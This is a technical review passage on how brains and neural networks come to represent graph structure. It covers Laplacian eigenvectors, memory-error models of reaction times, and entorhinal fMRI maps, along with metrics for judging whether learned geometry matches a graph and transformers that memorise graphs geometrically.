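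After watching a sequence for 35 minutes, participants marked what felt like natural breaks and tended to choose the steps between communities. Another experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Participants watched a random walk through 15 fractal-like images, each shown for one second, according to *Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation*. Schapiro and colleagues found that activity patterns were more similar for images from the same community.

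The triangle predicts this, but so do many simpler rules. One is that the brain responds similarly to pictures with similar neighbours. Two inner pictures share three of their four neighbours, while two pictures on either side of a border share none, so this rule gives the same result without any eigenvectors.

The effect can also be small. *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* (2024) recorded EEG from 32 people. The average correlation between the responses to two pictures was 0.35 within a community and 0.29 across a border that participants had learned. Across new borders it was 0.31, which did not differ reliably from either.

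### Slower responses at the borders

People respond faster to what they expect, so reaction times are an easier way to measure their expectations. Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, showed people a row of five squares, in which one or two turned red, and asked them to press the matching keys. There are 15 such combinations, one for each node of the graph. Each sequence had 1,500 steps and followed either the community graph or a 3 × 5 grid that wraps round in both directions, where every node also has four neighbours.

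Across 286 people, responses were 23 milliseconds faster on the community graph than on the grid. They were also 35 milliseconds faster for steps within a community than for steps between communities. This second difference may arise because a walk tends to stay in a community, so pictures from that community have appeared more recently. The researchers therefore tested 120 other people with sequences that included stretches visiting each node exactly once, and responses were still 36 milliseconds slower for steps between communities.

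A person who simply counted transitions would expect all four neighbours equally. Lynn and colleagues explain the difference by errors in memory. To count a transition, a person has to link each new picture to the one before it, and may recall an earlier picture by mistake. In their model, the probability of going $m$ steps too far back is

$$q(m) = (1-\eta)\,\eta^m, \qquad \eta = e^{-\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a better memory. If $\beta$ is 0.30, the person recalls the right picture 26% of the time, the one before it 19% of the time, and the one before that 14% of the time.

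The exponential form comes from assuming that the brain balances accuracy against effort. The error term is $\beta\sum_m q(m)\,m$, and the effort term, which grows with certainty, is $\sum_m q(m)\log q(m)$, the negative entropy of the memory. Minimising their sum, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives $\log q(m) = -\beta m + \text{constant}$.

Now suppose that picture $j$ has just appeared and the person goes $m$ steps too far back. The recalled picture $i$ appeared $m+1$ steps before $j$, and the probability of going from $i$ to $j$ in $m+1$ steps is $(P^{m+1})_{ij}$. After a long sequence, the person's estimate of the transition probabilities is the average over all sizes of error:

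$$\hat P = (1-\eta)\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\eta^m P^{m+1} = (1-\eta)\,P\,(I-\eta P)^{-1}.$$

This is almost the successor representation from the previous section. With $\gamma = \eta$, it equals $(M - I)(1-\eta)/\eta$, so the two tables are proportional except on the diagonal. Memory errors and prediction of future items therefore lead to the same relative expectations about which other item comes next.

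An eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is also an eigenvector of $\hat P$, and its weight is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\lambda}{1-\eta\lambda}.$$

On the community graph, this gives the following values.

| Patterns | What they mainly separate | Weight with perfect memory ($\lambda$) | Weight with $\beta = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing (constant) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | the three communities | 0.892 | 0.682 |
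| 2 | the two border nodes of a community | 0.159 | 0.047 |
| 8 | mostly inner nodes from one another | −0.250 | −0.055 |
| 2 | border nodes from inner nodes | −0.551 | −0.101 |

The memory errors act as a spectral filter that favours smooth patterns. The community patterns have 1.6 times the absolute weight of the strongest other informative pattern when memory is perfect, and 6.7 times when $\beta = 0.30$. As memory gets still worse, the weights of all patterns except the constant one shrink to zero, until the person expects every picture equally. The ratios between the shrinking weights approach those of $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, the filter that Chanpuriya and Musco derived for very long windows.

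With $\beta = 0.30$, the model assigns an average probability of 0.170 to a step within a community and 0.106 to a step across a border, although the true probability of each is 0.25. About a third of the missing probability goes to the current picture, because a walk can leave a picture and come back, and the rest goes to pictures more than one step away. The model also accounts for the slower responses on the wrapped grid. The grid's smoothest informative patterns have an eigenvalue of only 0.65, so they lose more weight, and the model assigns a permitted step an average probability of 0.119, compared with 0.164 on the community graph.

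Lynn and colleagues then tested steps that the graph doesn't allow. The new graph was a ring of 15 nodes, each with edges to the two nearest nodes on each side, and 78 people saw sequences with 50 forbidden jumps. If people only counted transitions, all the jumps would surprise them equally. The model, with $\beta = 0.30$, assigns an average expected probability of 0.055 to a picture two links away, 0.022 to one three links away and 0.014 to one four links away. People responded 28 milliseconds more slowly to jumps of three or four links than to jumps of two.

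The results for individuals are more mixed. Of 358 sequences on the community graph and the grid, 73 gave no sign that the person had learned any structure, and 40 fitted perfect memory best. The other 245 had an average $\beta$ of 0.30. Across these sequences, the model predicted reaction times better than models in which people know the exact transition probabilities up to three steps ahead. But on the stretches that visited each node once, a model with only one-step probabilities did better after a penalty for the number of parameters.

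Since a person who plans ahead would respond in the same way, Lynn and colleagues also measured memory errors directly. They showed people a series of letters and asked whether each one matched the letter one, two or three places back. Mistakes fell off exponentially with distance, with $\beta = 0.32$. This is close to the value from reaction times, but individuals' values from the two tasks were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.28, $p = 0.047$). People do make memory errors of the right kind, but it is less clear that these errors cause most of the effect at the borders.

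### A map in the entorhinal cortex

The entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, so it is a natural place to look for a map of a graph that has no spatial layout. Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, assigned 12 everyday objects to the nodes of an irregular graph. On the first day, 23 people saw the objects in a sequence of about 1,600 presentations that followed a walk on the graph, and pressed a button to report each one's orientation. The walk was random except that at least three other objects had to appear before any object was repeated.

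The next day, the same people saw seven of the objects in random order in a scanner. The study measured fMRI adaptation, the weaker response that a brain region gives to a stimulus when it has just represented something similar. If two objects have similar representations, showing one should reduce the response to the other.

In the entorhinal cortex on both sides of the brain, the response to an object grew with the number of links between it and the previous object. The increase was gradual, since responses also differed between objects two and three links apart. When the number of links and the average time between two objects during training were tested together, only the number of links predicted the response. A distance that ignored direction predicted the response, and one that included direction added nothing, so the order of the two objects didn't seem to matter. None of the participants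 had noticed any structure in the first day's sequence.

Garvert and colleagues then compared the number of links with two measures that add up all the paths between two objects. One was a version of the successor representation that uses $A$ in place of $P$. The other was communicability,

$$e^A = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2!} + \frac{A^3}{3!} + \dots,$$

which counts the paths of each length $r$ and divides by $r!$, so long paths count for little. Communicability also has a spectral filter, which gives an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ the weight $e^\mu$.

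All three measures matched the entorhinal signal. The peak $t$ statistics in the left and right hemispheres were 4.42 and 4.75 for the number of links, 4.80 and 4.66 for the successor measure, and 5.47 and 5.79 for communicability. These come from separate analyses, so the differences don't test one measure against another. Reaction times from 26 other people separated the measures better. With communicability in the same regression, neither the number of links nor straight-line distance on a drawing of the graph predicted reaction times, but communicability did ($p = 0.01$).

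The researchers also made a map by applying multidimensional scaling to the average responses for every pair of objects. Distances on the map had a correlation of 0.65 with the number of links between objects, and only 0.28% of randomly rearranged graphs did as well. But multidimensional scaling computes eigenvectors itself, as it did for the House votes, so a smooth map is evidence that the signal varies with distance and doesn't show that the brain has computed eigenvectors.

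Garvert and colleagues found no clear map outside the hippocampal region, perhaps because participants never had to use the graph. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* (Baram, Nili and colleagues, 2026) reports a map in a region at the front of the brain. This map appears with consolidation, the gradual stabilisation of memories.

### Carrying a structure over to new pictures

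A set of eigenvectors might remain useful when the pictures change, unlike a table of associations between particular pictures, because every large ring has the same slow waves whatever its nodes stand for. Mark, Moran and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* that people store such patterns and reuse them by stretching them to fit graphs of different sizes.

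Their main graph was hexagonal, with 36 nodes, six neighbours per node and edges that wrap round. If the nodes form six rows of six, the graph has three equally smooth waves in directions 60° apart, each with a sine and a cosine. These six patterns are the kind of waves that describe an idealised module of grid cells.

On the first day, half of the sixty participants learned two hexagonal graphs and the other half learned two graphs with communities. On the second day, everyone learned a hexagonal graph of new pictures by seeing one pair of neighbours at a time, but some neighbouring pairs never appeared. In the test, participants chose which of two pictures was closer to a target. Both were equally far from the target if only the links participants had seen were counted, but one was closer if the missing links were included.

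A simulated learner with the successor representation did worse than chance on these questions. It beat chance when it rebuilt the representation from only its seven most informative eigenvectors, because smooth patterns spread across the gaps. On the complete six-by-six graph, these seven would be the constant pattern and the six smoothest waves. A learner that already had the eigenvectors of hexagonal graphs and inferred the size of the new graph also succeeded.

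The first day's graphs distinguish these two explanations. Smoothing uses only the second day's pairs, so it should help both groups equally. But people who had learned hexagonal graphs got 54% of the questions right, compared with 50% for the others (one-tailed $p = 0.016$). A few participants who performed far above chance produced most of this difference, so at least for them, something about the structure had carried over.

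Mark and colleagues say their results leave open whether people use eigenvectors, and they expect an older model that builds graphs from structural rules to do well too. For graphs with communities, their own model replaces plain eigenvectors with hand-made patterns that record which community a node belongs to and which nodes connect to other communities.

In a second experiment, all 40 people learned a graph with communities on the second day. Those who had seen such graphs the day before reached a target picture in fewer steps. They also preferred pictures that led to other communities, even when this took them away from the target, so some of what they transferred may have been a habit of leaving the current community.

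Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, looked for reusable patterns in the brain. Over four days, 28 people learned hexagonal graphs of 36 and 42 nodes and community graphs of 35 and 42 nodes. Graphs of different sizes have no natural pairing between their nodes, so the researchers compared which parts of the brain had activity that varied together. They computed the principal components of activity recorded while a person saw one graph, using about 100 neighbouring voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan), and then calculated how much of the activity during another graph those components explained.

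In the right entorhinal cortex, components from hexagonal graphs explained activity during hexagonal graphs better than components from community graphs did ($t = 4.2$). The result also held in a region that an earlier study had identified. Community graphs showed no such effect. The method found little consistency there even between repeated scans of the same community graph, so this null result is weak evidence about whether knowledge of communities carries over.

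The hexagonal result fits the idea of reusable eigenvectors, but it fits an attractor network equally well, because an attractor also keeps the same cells active together in every environment. The principal components in this result are patterns across voxels, whereas the Laplacian eigenvectors are patterns across the graph's nodes. The comparison doesn't depend on which picture produced which response, so it can't show whether the activity followed those eigenvectors.

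### Distance codes and eigenvector codes

In a distance code, two pictures have similar representations if they are close on the graph. In an eigenvector code, a picture is represented by its values on a few smooth patterns. Researchers often can't tell from the shape of a map which code produced it. On a ring, for example, both codes give a circle, because a signal that depends only on the number of links between two pictures has sine and cosine waves as its principal components, with the slowest pair first. This follows from a theorem by Karkada and colleagues.

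The community graph is more useful because it contains pairs of pictures for which the predictions differ.

| | Linked pictures on either side of a border | Unlinked border pictures of one community |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links apart | 1 | 2 |
| Expected probability in the memory model, $\beta = 0.30$ | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Expected probability in the memory model, $\beta = 0.10$ | 0.081 | 0.094 |
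| Distance on the two smoothest eigenvectors | 1.14 | 0.44 |

The two border pictures of one community are not linked to each other, but each is linked to a border picture in a neighboring community. A code based on the number of links separating two pictures makes the linked pair more alike, whereas a code with only the two smoothest eigenvectors makes the unlinked pair much more alike. A reaction-time experiment could test this by occasionally jumping between the unlinked pictures, which the graph forbids. If people responded faster to those jumps than to the familiar steps across a border, the number of links could not explain the difference.

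Such a result still wouldn't show that the brain uses an eigenvector code, because the memory model and the successor representation make the same prediction when $\beta$ is below about 0.22. On a graph whose nodes all have the same degree, the successor representation is a weighted sum of all the eigenvectors, so an eigenvector code differs from it only if the brain drops the jagged eigenvectors altogether or represents the smooth ones separately.

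Experiments with pictures can't easily show whether the brain drops the less smooth eigenvectors. If it kept only the two smoothest, the three inner pictures of a community would have identical representations, whereas the successor representation gives each a different one. But the brain also responds to what the pictures look like, so its responses to them would differ in either case.

Neurons that each followed a single eigenvector would be clearer evidence for an eigenvector code. A neuron in a successor code responds most to one picture and less to pictures further away on the graph. If a neuron followed a single eigenvector, its response would vary with that eigenvector's values across the whole graph. On a long ring, a neuron following a higher-frequency eigenvector would have several evenly spaced peaks. Brain scans average over too many cells to show this directly, but recordings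 from single neurons might. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024) reports such recordings from people with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. As they watched a structured sequence of images, the neurons' combined activity came to resemble the underlying graph and also reflected the probability of upcoming images. A successor code and a weighted set of eigenvectors both predict that combination.

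None of these studies distinguishes the two codes in brain data. Garvert and colleagues compared the number of links with sums over paths, but didn't test the values of individual eigenvectors. The 2020 study by Mark and colleagues compared eigenvectors with successor models, but only in simulations and people's answers to questions, where the deciding factor was what people had learned the day before.

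## Measuring whether a representation follows a graph

Garvert and colleagues judged their brain map by how well its distances correlated with the number of links between objects. Studies of neural networks use similar scores, as well as scores based on energy or on the eigenvectors themselves. These scores measure different things, and a representation can do well on any one of them without matching the graph's eigenvectors.

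### Energy as a score

If concept $i$ has the vector $x_i$, the raw Dirichlet energy is

$$E(X) = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2 .$$

This falls when related concepts move closer together, but also when every vector shrinks, and it reaches zero if all the concepts land on one point. Vectors often differ in length from layer to layer, so raw energies from two layers of a network aren't comparable. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, therefore divide by the summed squared distance over all pairs:

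$$E_{\text{norm}}(X) = \frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{\sum_{i<j} \|x_i - x_j\|^2} .$$

Rescaling now cancels, and a complete collapse gives 0/0 instead of a perfect score.

Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Two points an angle $\theta$ apart have a squared distance of $2 - 2\cos\theta$, and the squared distances over all 21 pairs add up to 49. If the days are in calendar order, each of the seven edges has a squared length of 0.753, so the score is 5.27/49, or 0.108. If consecutive days lie two places apart on the circle, each edge has a squared length of 2.445 and the score is 0.349. Seven equidistant points score 7/21, or 0.333, because seven of the 21 pairs are edges.

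That share is also the average score for any arrangement with randomly shuffled labels, because shuffling makes every pair equally likely to be an edge. The circle in steps of two therefore scores slightly worse than chance, although its plot looks perfect.

The normalised energy is a weighted average of the non-zero Laplacian eigenvalues, divided by the number of nodes. Each eigenvalue's weight is the squared spread along its eigenvector. The energy can range from 0.108 to 0.543 on the weekday ring. On a 4 × 4 grid, the minimum is 0.037 and the chance level is 24/120, or 0.2. A score of 0.2 would therefore be good on the ring but no better than chance on the grid.

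Variation unrelated to the graph pulls the score towards chance. If equidistant differences make up half of the total squared distance, a perfect calendar circle scores only 0.22. Park and colleagues guarded against collapse differently, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Their results looked similar but noisier. If each coordinate is divided by its own standard deviation, a coordinate that contains only noise counts as much as one that contains the ring.

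### What the energy theorem requires

The theorem by Park and colleagues links low energy to principal components (PCs) under specific conditions. Any table of vectors $X$ can be written as a sum of terms $\sigma_k u_k w_k^\top$, where each $u_k$ is a unit-length pattern on the nodes and each $w_k$ is a unit-length direction in the representation space. The $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $w_k$. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how large each pattern is.

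Now fix $s$ distinct minimum sizes, $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_s > 0$. Among all tables with $\sigma_k \ge \epsilon_k$ for each $k$ up to $s$, take one with the least energy. The theorem says that its PCs are the eigenvectors $v_2, v_3, \dots$ in order. (With $s$ minimum sizes this gives $s-1$ informative PCs, since the constant pattern uses up one. The published statement counts one more, but centring leaves no spread in that last direction.)

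The directions $w_k$ are orthogonal, so the energy splits into $\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, u_k^\top L u_k$. To minimize it, each $\sigma_k$ up to $s$ can drop to its minimum $\epsilon_k$, and the rest can drop to zero. By a theorem of Ky Fan, any $m$ orthogonal unit patterns have a total energy of at least $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m$. Since the weights $\epsilon_k^2$ decrease with $k$, the lowest-energy choice takes the patterns in order, smoothest first.

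On a chain of the seven days of the week, for example, the two smoothest non-constant patterns have eigenvalues 0.198 and 0.753. With squared spreads of 4 and 1, the energy is 1.55 if the smoother pattern has the larger spread and 3.21 if it has the smaller one.

The condition rules out an exact circle as well as collapse. A circle has equal spread in two directions, but the theorem requires distinct singular values, so for a ring it gives an ellipse. The ellipse's long axis can point towards any day because the two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue. If the two minimum sizes are equal, the theorem still determines the plane but not its axes.

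The converse of the theorem doesn't hold, because a representation can have low energy without fully matching the eigenvectors. In the chain example, swapping the spreads puts the PCs in the wrong order, yet the normalised energy is still only 0.092, compared with 0.286 for equidistant points. On the ring, the cosine pattern alone reaches the minimum of 0.108, although it flattens the circle onto a line where three pairs of days coincide. Low energy shows that neighbours are close relative to other pairs, but a researcher also has to compare the PCs with the eigenvectors to establish the full match.

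### Distances and dissimilarities

Lepori and colleagues also use distance correlation. This is the correlation, across all pairs of nodes, between the straight-line distance separating the two nodes' vectors and the number of links separating the nodes on the graph. (Statisticians use the same name for a different quantity.) The table gives both scores for some arrangements of the weekdays.

| Graph | Arrangement of the days | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
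|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Circle in calendar order | 0.108 | 0.99 |
| Ring | Circle, consecutive days two places apart | 0.349 | −0.63 |
| Ring | Circle, consecutive days three places apart | 0.543 | −0.35 |
| Ring | Evenly spaced straight line | 0.214 | 0.47 |
| Chain | Arc from $v_2$ and $v_3$, equally wide | 0.068 | 0.80 |
| Chain | Evenly spaced straight line | 0.031 | 1.00 |

The two scores rank the star orders differently, because energy depends only on neighbours while distance correlation also uses distant pairs. On the chain, a straight line does better on both scores than the arc that the eigenvectors predict, so neither score directly measures agreement with the spectral embedding.

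Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a standard method in neuroscience, replaces distances with ranks. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, use it to study language models whose prompts redefine the order of the weekdays. They average the vectors for each day, subtract the mean of all the days, and measure the dissimilarity of each pair as one minus the cosine. They compute the rank correlation between these dissimilarities and a template, which for a ring of $N$ items sets the distance between items $i$ and $j$ to $\min(|i-j|,\, N-|i-j|)$.

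The calendar circle scores exactly 1, but so does any arrangement in which dissimilarity always rises with the number of links. RSA therefore can't test the exact proportions that the eigenvectors predict.

Mean-centring is essential because a language model's vectors share a large common component. In one of David and Fomin's models, the average cosine before centring was 0.986 for days adjacent in the redefined order and 0.979 for days adjacent in the calendar. Even after centring, cosine ignores length, so if the days lay on a straight line, all those on the same side of the centre would have a cosine of 1 with each other.

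### Comparing subspaces

A direct test compares the PCs with the Laplacian eigenvectors. For a chain, each PC can be compared with its corresponding eigenvector. For a ring, this one-by-one comparison can fail even when the match is perfect, because the PCs may be a rotated version of the predicted pair of eigenvectors. A 45° rotation reduces the cosine between each PC and its counterpart to 0.71, and a 90° rotation reduces it to zero.

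Principal angles avoid this by comparing whole subspaces. Let $U$ hold the concepts' scores on the first $r$ PCs, with each column scaled to length 1, and let $V$ hold $v_2, \dots, v_{r+1}$. The singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The first angle is the smallest between any pattern in one subspace and any pattern in the other. The second is the smallest among patterns orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. If every cosine is 1, the subspaces are the same, even if the individual PCs are rotated relative to the eigenvectors.

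Park and colleagues compared PCs and eigenvectors one at a time even for the ring and the square grid, so those figures depend partly on which rotation their software returned.

The number $r$ must not split a group of equal eigenvalues, so on a ring it should be even. On a 4 × 4 grid, 2, 3 and 5 work, but 1 and 4 each split a pair. Chance agreement rises with $r$. For $n$ concepts, a random subspace has an average squared cosine of $r/(n-1)$ with the predicted one, which is 0.33 for two PCs of seven weekdays and 0.13 for two PCs of a 16-node grid.

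Principal angles don't measure how much the vectors vary along each pattern, so a narrow ellipse matches as well as a circle. Checking the spectral filter also requires the variances.

### Shuffled labels and rival graphs

A shuffled-label test randomly reassigns the concepts to the existing vectors. This preserves every length and angle and removes only the link between geometry and graph. David and Fomin shuffled the labels 2,000 times for each of ten redefined orders.

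Seven days can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and 14 of these describe the same ring, since it can start on any day and run in either direction. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 14/5,040, or about 0.003, however good the match. For twelve months, 24 of the 479 million orders are equivalent, so this limit is negligible.

Scoring higher than shuffled labels shows that the geometry is related to the graph, but not that this graph is the right one. Weekdays evenly spaced along a line have a distance correlation of 0.47 with the ring, as the table shows, and could pass a test against shuffled labels. Scoring rival graphs on the same vectors addresses this problem. David and Fomin subtract the score for a line from the score for a ring. They also divide the distance between the first and last items by the typical distance between neighbours, which gives about 1 for a closed ring and much more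 for an open chain.

Anything else that orders the concepts, such as spelling or frequency, can also be a competing explanation for the geometry. David and Fomin compared three explanations for nine letter keys in a 3 × 3 block of a keyboard. In one model, the RSA score was 0.53 for keyboard distance, 0.31 for alphabetical order and 0.20 for reading order.

### Waves in smooth random data

Principal components can look like waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a list of 250 numbers from 50 flat steps of random height, then made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapping round to the start. The leading principal components of these copies were sines and cosines.

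Random shifts make the covariance between two positions depend only on how far apart they are, so by the theorem that Karkada and colleagues apply to words, the principal components (PCs) are waves here too. Su-Chan Park (2024) relates PCs to waves in the same way on lattices of any dimension, in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*. Slowly varying data have most of their variance in the slowest waves, so those are the first PCs. On a line, the PCs are only approximately waves, and plotting the first two against each other gives the horseshoe.

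Geneticists encountered this problem when mapping PCs of gene frequencies. People who live near one another tend to have similar gene frequencies, and the PCs rise and fall periodically across the map. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues published such patterns in 1994, and Novembre and Stephens explained them in 2008. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) warn that these patterns obscure the traces of real migrations.

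In neuroscience, Shinn showed in 2023 that smooth or shifted signals produce what he called phantom oscillations. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case where every neuron has the same bell-shaped response $z(t)$ but neuron $i$ responds with a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its activity is then approximately

$$a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of its response. The second term adds a component shaped like the slope of the bell, although the neurons encode only one signal.

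In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) stress that very different datasets can have the same PCs. Their examples include a single cloud of points, several separate clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

These waves do match the Laplacian prediction, but they are not evidence of an oscillation or of a system that computes eigenvectors. A useful control gives each node a random vector and repeatedly averages these vectors over neighbours until neighbouring nodes are as similar as in the real data. If the real principal components match the eigenvectors no better than the control's do, the match shows only that neighbouring nodes have similar vectors.

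Gradual change over time can produce the same effect. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, another blog post, describes looping curves in the principal components of a neural network's weights saved during training, and cites work by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein that explains these curves through random walks in many dimensions. If a prompt lists the weekdays once in order and the model's activations drift slowly through the text, the days will form an arc even if the activations don't reflect what the days mean. Presenting the days in a different order will reveal this, but shuffling the labels afterwards won't.

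### Averages and plots

Researchers usually average many activations for each concept before they compute PCs. Park and colleagues, for example, average over the last 50 words of the prompt. If the variance within each concept is nine times the variance between concepts, single activations from different concepts overlap heavily. But the mean of 50 independent activations has a within-concept variance only 0.18 times the variance between concepts, so a plot of the means looks clean. The model computes with single activations, so a fair report also gives their scatter around the mean.

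Averaging can also add structure. In a walk on a graph, the word before each concept is always one of its neighbours. If an activation is half the concept's own vector and half the previous word's, each concept's average activation moves towards the average of its neighbours' vectors. This mixing alone would lower the normalised energy of seven unrelated, equidistant vectors on the weekday ring from 0.333 to 0.154.

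A plot of two PCs leaves out the others, and choosing from many plots makes it more likely that one will match the graph by chance. Seven concepts, such as the days of the week, have at most six PCs, which make 15 pairs. In a network with 32 layers, that is 480 plots. If the days' positions were unrelated to the calendar, each plot would still show them in calendar order around the centre with probability 1/360, so on average 1.3 of the 480 would do so. Fixing the layer and components in advance, or including the search in the shuffled-label test, corrects for this.

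Scores computed only on the plotted components can also be too favourable. David and Fomin report that their RSA scores in two dimensions agree with those in the full space. This holds for their largest model (0.81 and 0.82), but in another model the score falls from 0.78 in two dimensions to 0.65 in the full space.

### What interventions add

None of these scores shows that the system uses the geometry. Interventions can, but they need baselines too. When Park and colleagues moved a node to another position on a ring by changing its PC scores, they recorded how often the model's top guess was a neighbour of the new position even without the intervention, which was 20% of the time. They also tried a random vector to check that the effect didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

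Interventions test different claims depending on which part of an activation they change. When David and Fomin replaced one weekday's whole activation with another's, their largest models answered with the day after the substitute. A random vector of the same length didn't have this effect, and in the later layers, neither did the real vector when placed at the wrong word. These models therefore read the day's identity from that activation. But a model that stored each day's successor in a table, with no circle, could respond in the same way. David and Fomin acknowledge that their test doesn't identify which geometric direction carries the effect. Changing only the coordinates in the predicted plane is a more specific test, especially when compared with an equally large change outside that plane.

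A positive result applies only to the task in the experiment. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if a researcher can decode it from the activations but it has no causal effect on the model's response. The same geometry can affect the model's prediction of the next word in a walk but be inert when the model answers a question about the graph.

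## Transformers that memorise a graph in their weights

A transformer can have enough weights to store every edge of a graph separately, so unlike word and node embeddings, it isn't forced to compress the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on lists of edges and found that the embeddings of related nodes were still close together.

### Two ways to store an edge

In these experiments, each node is a token, the unit that a language model reads and writes. The network reads node $u$ and has to predict one of its neighbours. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next node $v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

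In an associative memory, the node vectors $\Phi(u)$ are arbitrary and at right angles to one another, and a separate matrix $W$ holds the edges:

$$\text{logit}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{\text{edges } (a,b)} \Phi(a)\Phi(b)^\top .$$

If every vector has length 1, the logit is 1 when $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. On the weekday ring, the logit from Tuesday is 1 for Monday and Wednesday and 0 for every other day. Thursday and Saturday both get 0, so the memory does not record which of them is closer to Tuesday.

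A geometric memory stores the edges in the positions of the vectors instead of in such a table, and the logit is the dot product $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$. With the days on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday's logit is 0.62 for the adjacent days, −0.22 for days two steps away and −0.90 for days three steps away. The dot products reflect distances over several steps, although the training data contained only single steps.

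PCs alone can't always distinguish a lookup from a geometric embedding. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe a lookup with one dimension per edge, where each node has a 1 in the dimensions of its own edges and a 0 elsewhere. Two different nodes have a dot product of 1 if they are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The table of dot products is $D + A$, which on the weekday ring has the same eigenvectors as $L$, with the smoothest ones first. The first two PCs therefore show a perfect calendar circle, though no dot product reflects distances beyond one step. The lookup differs from an exact circle in its spectral filter. Its three pairs of PCs have variances in the ratio 3.25 to 1.55 to 0.20, whereas an exact circle has only the first pair, without the faster waves.

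For this reason, they also examine the similarity between distant nodes. They warn that UMAP, the method they use for three-dimensional plots of deep networks, can add global structure and so make a local arrangement look global.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star graph to make networks trained on next-token prediction fail. Many separate paths of equal length start from one root. The network receives a leaf and has to write out the path from the root to it. Only the first step requires a choice, since every later node has a single continuation. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes the first edge as harder to learn than the rest. When the prompt lists a new graph each time, transformers fail even on small graphs and guess the first step at random.

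Noroozizadeh and colleagues had the network memorise one fixed graph. One version of the graph had 10,000 paths from a shared root. Each path had six nodes including the root, so the graph had about 50,000 nodes. Other versions had paths of up to ten nodes. The training data contained every edge in both directions, plus complete paths for 75% of the leaves. The test used the remaining leaves, whose paths the network had seen only as separate edges. Accuracy on these paths was as high as 100%, depending on the graph. A random guess at the first step would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

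The network also succeeded when the path examples trained it only on the first node after the root. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, gave similar results.

This is hard to explain with an associative memory. To get from the leaf to the first node, the network would have to look up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on, within one prediction. A partly correct chain of lookups would provide no training signal, so the network would have to learn the whole chain at once. Related results suggest that this takes time exponential in the path's length, but nobody has proved it for this task.

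The Laplacian shows how a geometric memory would make the task easy. Some of its eigenvectors are 0 at the root and have the same profile along every path, scaled by a number $c_i$ for each path. With five nodes beyond the root, the profile $\sin(\pi k/11)$ at $k$ steps from the root (0.28, 0.54, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.99) gives an eigenvector whenever the $c_i$ add up to zero. With $d$ paths, there are $d-1$ independent eigenvectors of this kind, all with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, 0.081.

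In the embedding from these eigenvectors, each path is a straight ray from the root with its own direction. A leaf points in the same direction as the first node of its path, so one comparison finds the answer. For 10,000 paths, the exact embedding needs 9,999 dimensions, but the network for the six-node paths had only 384. However, random directions in 384 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.05 of zero, so the directions of the paths can still be far apart.

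The trained vectors had this arrangement. On average, a leaf was more similar to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths.

To test whether the network needs this geometry, they froze the node vectors at their random starting values and trained everything else. The network failed the path task even after 50,000 passes through the data. *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026), an unreviewed replication on graphs with ten paths, reports about 60% accuracy on whole paths with trainable vectors and 0% with frozen ones. However, the replication's frozen network got only 0.5% of the edges right. It hadn't memorised the graph, so its failure on paths doesn't show that lookups are hard to combine. A more direct test would be to move one leaf's vector onto another path's ray and check whether the predicted first node changes to match.

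### Ruling out the easy explanations

The path examples might have caused the geometry, since knowing whole paths helps the network predict them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore trained a network on edges alone, and leaves still lay closer to the first nodes of their own paths than to those of other paths. When they then trained this network on the first step of some paths, it reached high accuracy on unseen paths. This accuracy usually fell sharply with further training, perhaps because the new training damaged the network's memory of the edges.

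Limited capacity probably doesn't explain why the network learns a geometry instead of a lookup. Nichani and colleagues proved that a layer with $m$-dimensional frozen vectors and at least $m^2$ weights can store roughly $m^2$ associations. For $m = 384$ this is about 147,000, more than the roughly 100,000 directed edges in the graph with six-node paths. A lookup also fit in experiments on four tiny graphs, where networks with frozen vectors and a single trained layer between input and output memorised every edge. When the vectors were trainable, the same networks developed a geometry.

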